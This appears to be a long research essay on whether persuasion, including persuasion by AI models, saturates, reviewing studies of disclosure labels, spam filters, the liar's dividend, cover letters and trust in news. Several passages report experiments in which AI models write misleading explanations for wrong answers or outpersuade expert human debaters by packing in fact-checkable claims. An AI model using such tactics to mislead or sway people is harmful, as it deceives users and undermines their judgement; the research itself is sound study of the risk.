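When a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him, he may recognise a tactic, because he knows that assistants compliment customers to sell clothes. He then sees the compliment as part of the sale rather than an opinion about the jacket, and responds differently, perhaps by asking his wife what she thinks. He may still buy the jacket. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* that coping with a persuader can consist of analysing and interpreting the message, and doesn't necessarily lead to resistance. Knowing about the tactic also doesn't help a customer who is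 too pleased by the compliment to notice that the assistant is using it.

Most studies find that persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively and think less well of what marketers do, but the results vary considerably, according to Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi's meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021).

In the 2020 meta-analysis, Eisend and colleagues studied one common way of prompting this knowledge: telling people that somebody has paid for what they are reading or watching (for example, with "#spon" on a post). They pooled 473 effects from 61 papers, with 278,791 participants. Disclosures made people more likely to recognise advertising, understand its purpose and resist it. They also lowered people's opinion of the brand and made the content less credible, but had no significant effect on what people intended to do, such as buy the product.

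People who merely recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better and thought no worse of it. Their opinion of the brand fell only if they also understood that somebody was trying to influence them. A label that people notice without thinking about the motive behind it could therefore help the advertiser.

These results may also be less reliable than they seem, because Eisend and colleagues checked for publication bias with a method that Korkames and colleagues consider discredited.

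A disclosure reminds people of a motive immediately, but the saturation argument depends on people gradually learning more about persuasion as they encounter more of it. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) tested this in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, using 162 datasets from 140 papers. People had more persuasion knowledge where advertising spending was higher, but only up to a certain level. Above that level, higher spending went with less knowledge.

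The rise fits the saturation argument, but the fall comes at high levels of advertising, where wariness should keep growing if the argument is right. People surrounded by advertising may stop thinking about it, or the biggest spenders may use forms that are harder to recognise. Nobody randomly assigned advertising spending, so the rise or the fall could reflect some other difference between the people in the studies. More knowledge also doesn't guarantee more resistance. In the experiment by Bell and colleagues, tripling the share of advertising did not stop repeated claims from seeming truer.

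### Are people wary to begin with?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Misinformation reloaded?*, doubts that people need much teaching. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people evolved to be vigilant by default. Communication can last only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, because listeners who kept believing harmful lies would do better to stop listening. So listeners must have ways to sort good information from bad. Mercier thinks that they compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means well. If a claim fails these checks, they keep their old opinion. As evidence, he cites many cases of mass persuasion that achieved little, including election campaigns and authoritarian propaganda.

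If Mercier is right that people are vigilant by default, we should worry less about persuasion in general, but his theory does not support premise 3 of the saturation argument. Participants in experiments on AI persuasion are already vigilant, so the effects that researchers measure reflect that vigilance. Default vigilance therefore gives no reason to expect those effects to shrink as messages multiply.

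A serious objection is that each of Mercier's checks depends on information the listener may not have. Someone who knows nothing about drug prices can't compare a claim about them with prior knowledge. If an AI system offers relevant statistics in calm, competent prose, the listener has what look like good reasons to accept the claim. Mercier holds that good arguments ought to change people's minds, so a persuader who can make a bad case look good would succeed even with a listener whose vigilance is working properly.

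The evolutionary argument is also about average benefit. Listening to other people can be beneficial over a lifetime even if a few well-made lies do great damage. And some lapses are hard to explain by a lack of information, since repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know it is false.

### Filters, blockers and unanswered calls

Some defences protect people without their having to learn anything. A spam filter uses reports from many users, so it can protect someone who has never seen a particular fraud. Google says that Gmail's filters block more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing (emails that impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money) and malicious software.

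If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 emails, a sender who used to reach a million people now reaches a thousand. A sender who pays almost nothing per email can make up the loss by sending a thousand times as many, but a company that pays people to make telephone calls can't afford to do the same. Filters that stop a fixed share of messages therefore deter expensive persuasion much more than cheap persuasion, and AI makes both emails and calls cheaper.

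Screening calls is cruder, because people often ignore every number they don't recognise. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they didn't generally answer their mobile phones to unknown numbers. This fits the fall in telephone contact that Mann and Haenschen cite. Screening is also a clear cross effect, since nuisance callers have made it harder for a campaign volunteer or a hospital to get through.

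Persuaders have found ways around each of these defences. Spammers reword their emails, and callers display a false local number. Some websites hide their articles from anyone using an advertisement blocker, and some advertising companies pay to get on a blocker's list of acceptable advertisements. Advertisers can also put their message into the article itself as sponsored content, which lacks the separate server and surrounding code that blockers usually use to recognise an advertisement.

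Tools that block unwanted messages need some feature that distinguishes them from wanted ones. A language model can word each email differently, so a spam filter can no longer catch mass emails by their similarity to each other. The filter can still check the sender and the links, and email providers can use language models too, so it isn't obvious who gains. A chatbot's slanted answers are harder to block because the user asked for them, and a tool that blocked them would block the chatbot itself.

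### Telling people that a message comes from AI

Lawmakers have tried to help audiences by requiring labels, as the European Union's AI Act does for some AI-made content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which labels made no difference to persuasion. In 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, write messages in favour of four policies that few people argue about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group of participants was told that the message came from an expert AI, another that it came from a human expert, and a third saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

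Messages with the AI label raised support by 0.11 points more than messages with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably cost them less than two of their nearly ten points. (There was no group without a persuasive message, so part of those ten points may come from asking people the same question twice, but that would affect all the labels alike.)

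The AI label did worse than the human expert label by 1.04 points overall, which could easily be chance, and by 1.82 points after Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who had not believed their label. Among older participants, the gap was 3.13 points and statistically significant. Some people may well prefer a human expert, but that preference is small compared with the effect of the message.

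Other experiments found a larger penalty. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, report that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. People can rate an argument poorly and still shift toward its conclusion, so these findings conflict less with the null result than they seem to.

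The labelling experiment does not show that its participants lacked vigilance. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so readers who judged the messages by their content had no reason to discount them. The label also identified an author but not a motive, and in the research on sponsorship it was the motive that lowered people's opinion of the brand. Readers have less reason to be suspicious of a message labelled "An expert AI model wrote this" than of one labelled "a drug company instructed an AI model to win your support".

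*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants all read the same message arguing against their own position on a policy. Some believed that people had written it and others that an AI had. Those who credited it to AI were more open to the opposing case, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile toward the other side. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade anyone.

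Openness to a message is only a step toward accepting it. Still, these participants had persuasion knowledge about human opponents and did not apply it to a machine, which looks like an advantage that AI persuaders could lose. If people came to think of chatbots as salespeople, the advantage would shrink for every company that used them. Gallegos and colleagues warn that their results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024. This seems the most plausible way that learning could lead to saturation, because it only requires people to discover that AI can act on a company's behalf.

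### Forty answers, thirty of them wrong

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether people grow warier of an AI that keeps misleading them. The 205 participants each worked through 40 exam-style questions on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong but came with explanations written to support them. Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations. It is well behind today's best models, but the researchers had removed its least convincing explanations.

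Participants were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they said they had relied on their own knowledge. In those cases, their average trust rating was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. About two thirds of the time they relied on the explanation instead, and the averages were 4.59 and 4.53, a difference that could be due to chance. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. This is close to what the objection to Mercier would predict, that vigilance works well where people know something about the subject and badly where they don't.

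The results also varied by subject. Wrong answers scored higher than correct ones in biology and medicine (5.10 to 4.76) but lower in politics and history (3.71 to 5.00). The politics and history result is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about political persuasion, although people may know more about the history in an exam question than about the policies in a campaign.

Trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over 40 questions. The averages that Fan and colleagues plot fall by about 0.4 points, from 4.9 to 4.5. Either decline is small after 30 wrong answers. It may not reflect learning, because people might give lower ratings when they are tired from answering questions for 45 minutes. A comparison group given mostly correct answers would have helped to settle this.

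Fan and colleagues also report what looks like much stronger learning, but the pattern could arise without any learning. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one "detected attack" and nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. They counted an attack as detected when the participant gave a trust rating of 1 to 3, so participants with ten in a row tend to be people who give low ratings in general.

This pattern can appear without any learning. Suppose, in an invented example, that half the participants are distrustful and give a low rating 80 per cent of the time, while the other half do so 20 per cent of the time. After one low rating, the chance that the next is also low is 68 per cent. After ten in a row, that chance rises to 80 per cent, because the participant is almost certainly from the distrustful half.

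A more direct test in the same experiment found no learning from one question to the next. Participants trusted an answer almost equally whether the previous explanation had been misleading or sound. Their general trust in AI also hardly changed between the start and end of the session. While 10.1 per cent went from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", 10.9 per cent went the other way.

### What people need in order to learn

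Fan and colleagues do not describe telling participants which answers were wrong. Without that information, a person could read 30 misleading explanations and not learn to distrust them. Someone who buys a bad pen finds out when it leaks, and can then distrust the advertisement. A voter who believes a false statistic about crime may never find out that it was false, and most people don't spot the inaccurate claims that AI persuaders make. If a person discovers one in every 500 false claims, they will encounter an average of 500 before discovering the first, and by then they may not remember who made the others.

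Learning also requires a tactic that marks out dishonest persuaders. By Bayes' rule, seeing a tactic changes the odds that a persuader is dishonest as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{tactic} \mid \text{dishonest})}{P(\text{tactic} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose there is one swindler for every 100 honest callers, half of swindlers ask for payment in gift cards, and one in 10,000 honest callers does. A request for gift cards then multiplies the odds that the caller is a swindler by 5,000, from 1:100 to 50:1. If swindlers and honest callers are equally likely to quote statistics, hearing a statistic doesn't change the odds. People who grew wary of statistics anyway would reject honest callers at the same rate as swindlers.

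Fan's experiment fits this reasoning. Flattering and emotional explanations generally earned less trust than neutral ones, which suggests that people have already learned to discount flattery. The two most successful combinations of techniques both used citations or statistics in a neutral tone, as honest experts do. Gallegos and colleagues chose a similar style for their policy messages and suspect that readers might penalise an AI author more if it told personal stories.

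Audiences will have years to get used to persuasive AI, compared with 45 minutes in an experiment, but the extra time helps only if they get feedback. A persuader can also change tactics faster than one person can learn to recognize them. Spam filters keep up because they pool reports from many people, a few of whom discovered that a message was fraudulent. When chatbot conversations stay private, one user's discovery doesn't protect other users. They could pool their experience in the same way if they compared notes or if outside researchers could read the conversations.

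## Does distrust of persuaders fall on honest sources too?

People who cannot tell dishonest persuaders from honest ones can protect themselves only by trusting all of them less. Honest persuaders then find it harder to convince anyone, even of things that are true.

### The cost of discounting correctly

Suppose a shopper thinks there is an even chance that a food supplement works, and then reads an online review of it. An honest reviewer praises the supplement with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't, since honest people make mistakes. A manipulator in the manufacturer's pay always praises it. If a share $m$ of reviewers are manipulators and the shopper can't tell which ones, Bayes' rule gives

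$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{0.9(1-m)+m}{[0.9(1-m)+m]+[0.1(1-m)+m]} = \frac{0.9+0.1m}{1+m}$$

| Share of manipulators | Belief after praise | Belief after criticism | How often the shopper judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Half | 63% | 10% | 70% |
| Nine in ten | 52% | 10% | 54% |

(The last column assumes that the shopper goes by whatever the one review says.)

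Praise moves the shopper's belief by 40 percentage points when all reviewers are honest, but by only 2 points when nine in ten are manipulators. The manipulators make honest reviews less persuasive, which is the negative cross effect that premise 3 of the saturation argument requires, and they weaken their own reviews by the same amount.

The shopper is also not deceived, in the sense that when reviews leave her 52 per cent sure a supplement works, supplements like it do work 52 per cent of the time. But she now judges correctly only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Although each manipulative message hardly changes what she believes, together they stop her from learning almost anything from reviews.

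Criticism remains fully credible because manipulators never write it. For the same reason, a company's admission that its product is faulty remains believable. Criticism would lose this protection if a rival manufacturer started paying for bad reviews.

The shopper also needs to know roughly how many reviewers are manipulators. If she assumes none are when nine in ten are, she will be 90 per cent sure when she should be 52 per cent sure. If she makes the opposite mistake, she will ignore reviewers who are right nine times out of ten.

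### Does one deception reduce trust in everyone?

In *The Defensive Consumer* (2007), Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie reported that a deceptive advertisement made people respond worse to later advertisements, including those from other companies (Florida State University, 2007). One of their examples is a photo-finishing service that advertises a well-known brand of paper and then prints on an inferior one. They call the process defensive stereotyping, in which the customer comes to think badly of advertising in general and so finds the next advertiser less believable.

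Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that when products fell short of people's expectations, the resulting distrust carried over to unrelated products and companies.

Some of this spillover is reasonable. Suppose a customer thinks there is an even chance that either 10 per cent or 50 per cent of advertisers are dishonest. She should expect 30 per cent to be dishonest, and about 43 per cent after one randomly chosen advertiser deceives her. But someone who has already dealt with hundreds of advertisers has much better evidence about how common dishonesty is, so one more deception should hardly change their estimate. A strong reaction to a single deception in an experiment therefore doesn't imply that distrust will keep growing as deceptions accumulate.

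People can also lose trust in a category of sources without becoming harder to convince of particular claims. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (2024), Sacha Altay and colleagues varied the share of false headlines that participants saw. Those who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but they didn't rate individual headlines as less accurate.

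Warnings seem to affect particular judgements more. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). All three reduced belief in true information as well as false information.

Whether such a warning does more good than harm depends on how much of the information people see is false. Suppose a warning lowers belief in false stories by ten points and in true stories by two. For someone who sees 50 of each, the warning is clearly useful. But if only five stories in 100 are false, it removes 5 × 10 = 50 points of mistaken belief and 95 × 2 = 190 points of correct belief. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the average internet user sees very little misinformation. If they are right, warnings could easily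 do more harm than good.

### The liar's dividend

Once everyone knows that fakes are common, guilty people can take advantage of this doubt by dismissing true evidence as fake. The benefit they get is called the liar's dividend.

Suppose that one politician in ten takes bribes and that real recordings expose half of those who do. If forgers also make a fake recording of one innocent politician in 1,000, about 98 per cent of the politicians who appear in recordings are guilty. If they fake one innocent politician in 20, only about 53 per cent are. The real recordings are as accurate as before, but voters can no longer rely on them. This doubt also helps innocent politicians, because a forger can no longer end their careers so easily.

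The dividend depends on how common voters think fakes are. If fakes are rare but voters believe forgers target one innocent politician in 20, corrupt politicians still get the full benefit. Alarming news about deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio made with AI) could therefore help corrupt politicians even if almost nobody makes deepfakes of politicians.

On this account, a politician's denial should make no difference, since guilty and innocent politicians would both deny the charge. But in survey experiments with American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians kept more support after a scandal if they falsely called the story misinformation. Perhaps the denial reminds people that fakes exist, or gives supporters an excuse to stay loyal.

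The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. The video result is reassuring only while people think video is hard to fake.

### When AI makes a costly signal cheap

Messages can become less informative even if nobody lies. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write a letter explaining how they would do it, while one who doesn't would need much longer and probably won't bother. An employer can therefore learn something about the programmer from the letter. Economists call such a letter a costly signal, following Michael Spence's work in the 1970s. The signal works only while it is harder to send for people who lack the ability, and an AI model can now write a tailored letter for anybody in seconds.

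Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this affected Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024 and 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score how closely each letter addressed the job, with a large penalty for letters the worker had copied almost word for word from another application.

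Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who spent longer on their letters tailored them more and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. An increase of one standard deviation in a letter's tailoring score improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when the average asking price was $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted which hired workers would complete the job. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones came from workers who had spent less time on them.

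Applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period. But the $26 and $15 figures cover only the applications that employers probably looked at, so unread letters cannot explain the drop.

Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT to estimate who would lose if letters gave employers no information. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost jobs to cheaper competitors once their letters no longer set them apart. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, which roughly made up for the employers' loss from hiring less able people.

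The simulation exaggerates what had happened by 2024, because letters still had more than half of their earlier value to employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, provide a useful check. They examined 5.8 million applications on the same website from January to September 2023, a period that includes the launch of its AI letter-writing tool in April. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance of hearing back from the employer fell by 52 per cent. (GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not be responsible for the whole drop.)

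The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so workers who still wrote their own letters got less credit for the effort. This is a clear case of honest senders becoming less persuasive because other people's messages had become easier to produce, and it happened in a real market where employers had money at stake.

The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone in the same field. These employers may have noticed sooner that the letters had changed.

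Employers then paid more attention to workers' records on the website. The correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22 per cent. A record is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. Able workers could still have lost jobs to less able ones without changing the total number hired, but the study found no sign of the fall in wages that Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts.

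### Readers who trust AI-assisted writers more

Ordinary readers don't seem to have become as wary of polished writing as these employers have. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. AI models then wrote alternative paragraphs, which the participants could edit. Other people rated both versions and, on average, thought the writers of the AI-assisted ones were better educated and more confident.

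In June 2026, the researchers tested whether these impressions affected trust. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each paragraph they read and let them pass any of it on to the writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some. Readers who trusted the writer therefore had a reason to give more. The readers, who did not know that AI had helped with any of the paragraphs, gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The difference was 2.49p where the AI had changed people's impression of the writer a lot and 0.58p where it had changed it little. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs also moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale.

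The writers' characters can hardly explain the extra trust, because both kinds of paragraph came from the same group of people. Readers apparently still took good writing as a sign of a good writer, even though hundreds of millions of people were using AI to write by then. Unlike people who read a stranger's opinion online, employers on Freelancer.com find out whether the person they hired can do the job.

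The experiment shows that AI assistance can give its users an advantage at the expense of people who write for themselves. Röttger and colleagues expect that such advantages may in time make writing weaker evidence of a person's competence, as has already happened with cover letters. The experiment would not reveal a general loss of trust, because readers who had become equally suspicious of everything would have given both groups less money and the gap would have stayed the same.

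### Trust in the news

If audiences were learning to distrust everybody, trust in the news should have fallen, and over the long run it has. Gallup asks Americans how much they trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly (*Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*). In 1972, 68 per cent had at least a fair amount of trust. By 2025 the figure was 28 per cent, the lowest on record, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that it recovered to 33 per cent in 2026.

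The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, found that trust in news has fallen in many other countries. For its latest Digital News Report, it surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). On average, 37 per cent trusted the news, down from 48 per cent in 2015, according to ECO's *Confiança nas notícias a nível global atinge nível mais baixo* (2026). MAM's *Nedůvěřiví Češi. Zprávám věří pouhých 31 procent lidí* (2026) reports that the average was 40 per cent a year earlier and that trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets.

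These figures depend heavily on the question. The Reuters Institute found that 25 per cent of people in the United States trust most news most of the time, down five points in a year. But Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) found that 62 per cent of Americans have at least some trust in what national news organisations tell them, up six points in a year. The surveys also took place at different times, as Gallup and Pew asked in the autumn, after the Reuters Institute had published its report. A change over a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

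The long decline is real, but there are several reasons not to blame it simply on persuasive technology. One is that much of it came too early for AI or targeted online advertising to have caused it. Gallup's figure had already dropped to 53 per cent by 1997 and 44 per cent by 2004, before most people had heard of social media and long before chatbots could write persuasive text. That was about two thirds of the total fall from 1972 to 2026. Cable television and political talk radio were spreading in those years, so older technology may have contributed.

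Trust in the media also changes differently across political groups. Between 2025 and 2026, it rose from 8 to 22 per cent among Republicans and slipped from 51 to 50 per cent among Democrats. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the overall recovery mainly to Republicans. Both groups are exposed to the same advertisements, chatbots and social media, so general wariness of persuasion can't easily explain why trust nearly tripled in one group and barely changed in the other.

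Party politics is a more likely cause. Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026) reports that since the early 2000s, each party's supporters have tended to think better of the media's watchdog role when the other party holds the presidency. The latest Republican figures don't fit this pattern neatly, since 73 per cent took the favourable view under Donald Trump in 2026, up from 67 per cent under Joe Biden in 2024.

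A general loss of trust is also hard to reconcile with the figures for social media. Pew Research Center reports that the share of Americans with at least some trust in information from social media sites rose from 34 per cent in 2016 to 38 per cent in 2026. Trust in national news organisations fell from 76 to 62 per cent over the same decade. If people were learning from experience to distrust persuasion, trust in social media sites, where they meet so much of it, should have been among the first to fall, though it was low to begin with.

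Finally, people may trust "the news" less because more of it now reaches them through social media and video sites, which they trust less than established outlets. Someone who used to watch the evening bulletin but now gets half her news from strangers' videos may well trust the news she sees less overall, while trusting the bulletin as much as ever. Advanced Television notes that trust in most individual news brands has held up, and MAM quotes Richard Fletcher, a co-author of the report, saying that where trust in brands has fallen, it has mostly fallen less than trust in news generally. There are exceptions, such as CBS News and Fox News, which ECO says both fell ten points in a year.

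### A newspaper that gained from distrust

A trusted outlet may even attract more readers when people worry more about fakes. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. In one, readers saw pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated, and they got only 28 per cent right. Readers in the control quiz had to say where photographs had been taken, and they got 88 per cent right.

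The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in every news source and platform the researchers asked about. Trust fell even in an honest source, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, but only by about 0.02 points from an average of roughly 2.9 out of 3. Across all the sources, trust fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, half the drop that Campante and colleagues had reported in an earlier version of the paper.

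Yet these readers used the newspaper more. They visited its website 2.5 per cent more often than the control group over the next three days, and about 1.5 per cent more often over two weeks. After five months, the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher, so about a third fewer had cancelled.

Campante and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how much people trust a source from how much they need it. Suppose that fakes raise a careful newspaper's error rate from 2 to 3 per cent and a social media feed's from 10 to 25 per cent. Readers should trust both less, but they now have a stronger reason to choose the newspaper. A source can therefore lose trust and gain influence, so surveys of trust alone can't show whether honest sources are losing their audience.

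The effect on subscriptions was small in absolute terms, about 35 people among the 6,158 subscribers the researchers could follow. The quiz also came from the newspaper itself, which may have led readers to see the paper as a protection from fakes. And because nearly all the participants already subscribed, the experiment provides little evidence about how distrust affects outlets that people don't yet know. A new outlet with careful reporters has no long record of accurate stories to draw on, and like a newcomer on Freelancer.com, it may no longer get noticed for good writing.

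## Does persuasion by AI show signs of saturating?

Most of the evidence on crowding and wariness comes from advertisements, campaigns and job applications, because researchers have only recently begun to study AI persuaders. Some of their results show diminishing returns to one persuader's own efforts. Larger models persuade only slightly better than smaller ones, and each further fact that an AI includes in a conversation seems to add less than the one before. These results look like saturation, but they are not cross effects. Support for the saturation argument would have to come from evidence of audience fatigue, meaning that people respond less to an AI persuader because they have already dealt with others.

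### Larger models

In March 2025, Kobi Hackenburg, Paul Röttger, Ben Tappin and three colleagues published a test of 24 language models in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The models, which ranged from very small to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, wrote messages of about 200 words on American policy questions, and nearly 26,000 Americans took part. One AI message moved opinions by 5.77 points on average, about as much as a message written by a person. According to Bocconi University, where Röttger works, the best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times larger than the biggest tested would move opinions by less than one additional point.

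Persuasiveness levelled off as models got larger because even fairly small models could write a competent short message. The smallest models were more likely to write something incoherent or off topic, and after the researchers adjusted for this, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. The same levelling off could have occurred among readers who had never seen a persuasive message before.

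In a conversation, a model can also answer objections and choose its next argument based on them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI that tried to persuade them, while a control group had no such conversation.

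A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversations as 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than the messages. (The lower figure may be a slip, since 2.94 is 48 per cent of the 6.1 points they give for GPT-4o's message.)

The conversations also showed diminishing returns to size. The researchers measured size by compute, the number of calculations that go into a model's initial training. If $C_0$ is the compute behind a leading model of early 2025, their fitted line for a model with compute $C$ is

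$$E = 10.6 + 1.59 \log_{10}(C/C_0)$$

where $E$ is the effect in points. Ten times the compute raises the effect from 10.6 to 12.2 points, and a hundred times raises it to 13.8. Doubling the effect would take more than four million times the compute, if anyone believed the line that far out.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model answers people, is a cheaper way to make it more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.50 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the gain the line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose each reply. This raised a small version of the open model Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

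The weak returns to model size could make crowding worse. If a small model that anyone can download persuades nearly as well as the largest models, far more persuaders can afford to talk to the same people than if persuasion required the largest models, which only a few companies could supply.

For a while it also looked as though AI might level off at human persuasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. But results varied widely between studies, and nine of the 12 estimates came from GPT-4 or older models. Experiments with newer models have since found a clear difference.

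### AI against expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the experiments with debaters discussed earlier. The full set covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, a human or an AI argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants did not know which they were talking to. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

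The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back about the top tenth. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

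Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group with people who had chatted with an AI about something unpolitical:

| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

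(The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems they competed against after coaching, which did slightly better than the average over all the studies.)

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read the instructions it had followed, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

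AI also did better when money was at stake. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence.

These experiments give no sign that AI's persuasiveness has stopped at the level of the best humans. Its lead appears to come from writing longer replies faster. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held AI replies to about 51 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

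### More facts in one conversation

Slowing the AI down also cut its claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of claim density. In symbols,

$$E = a + b \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of claims and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of $n$ adds the same amount to the effect, and the marginal effect of one more claim is $b/n$, which shrinks as the claims pile up.

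The slowed-down AI lost 4.2 points when it went from 37 claims to 12, so $b$ is roughly $4.2/\ln(37/12)$, or 3.7. One more claim would then add about 0.3 points to a conversation that already has 12, and about 0.1 to one that has 37.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of the claims. The researchers also changed the length and speed of the replies, and people enjoyed the slower conversations less. The coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation, so something other than the number of claims must have helped them. Still, when the AI slowed down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned fell most. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. We would expect this pattern if the AI persuades people mostly through information.

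The flattening curve could produce a cross effect if several persuaders on the same side draw on the same stock of facts. Suppose a voter hears 37 claims from one chatbot and then 37 new ones from another that supports the same policy. If the curve applied to all 74 claims together, the second conversation would add $3.7 \times \ln 2$, or about 2.6 points, compared with 12.9 points for the average AI conversation in these experiments. The second chatbot would then seem only a fifth as persuasive, although the voter had moved further in total.

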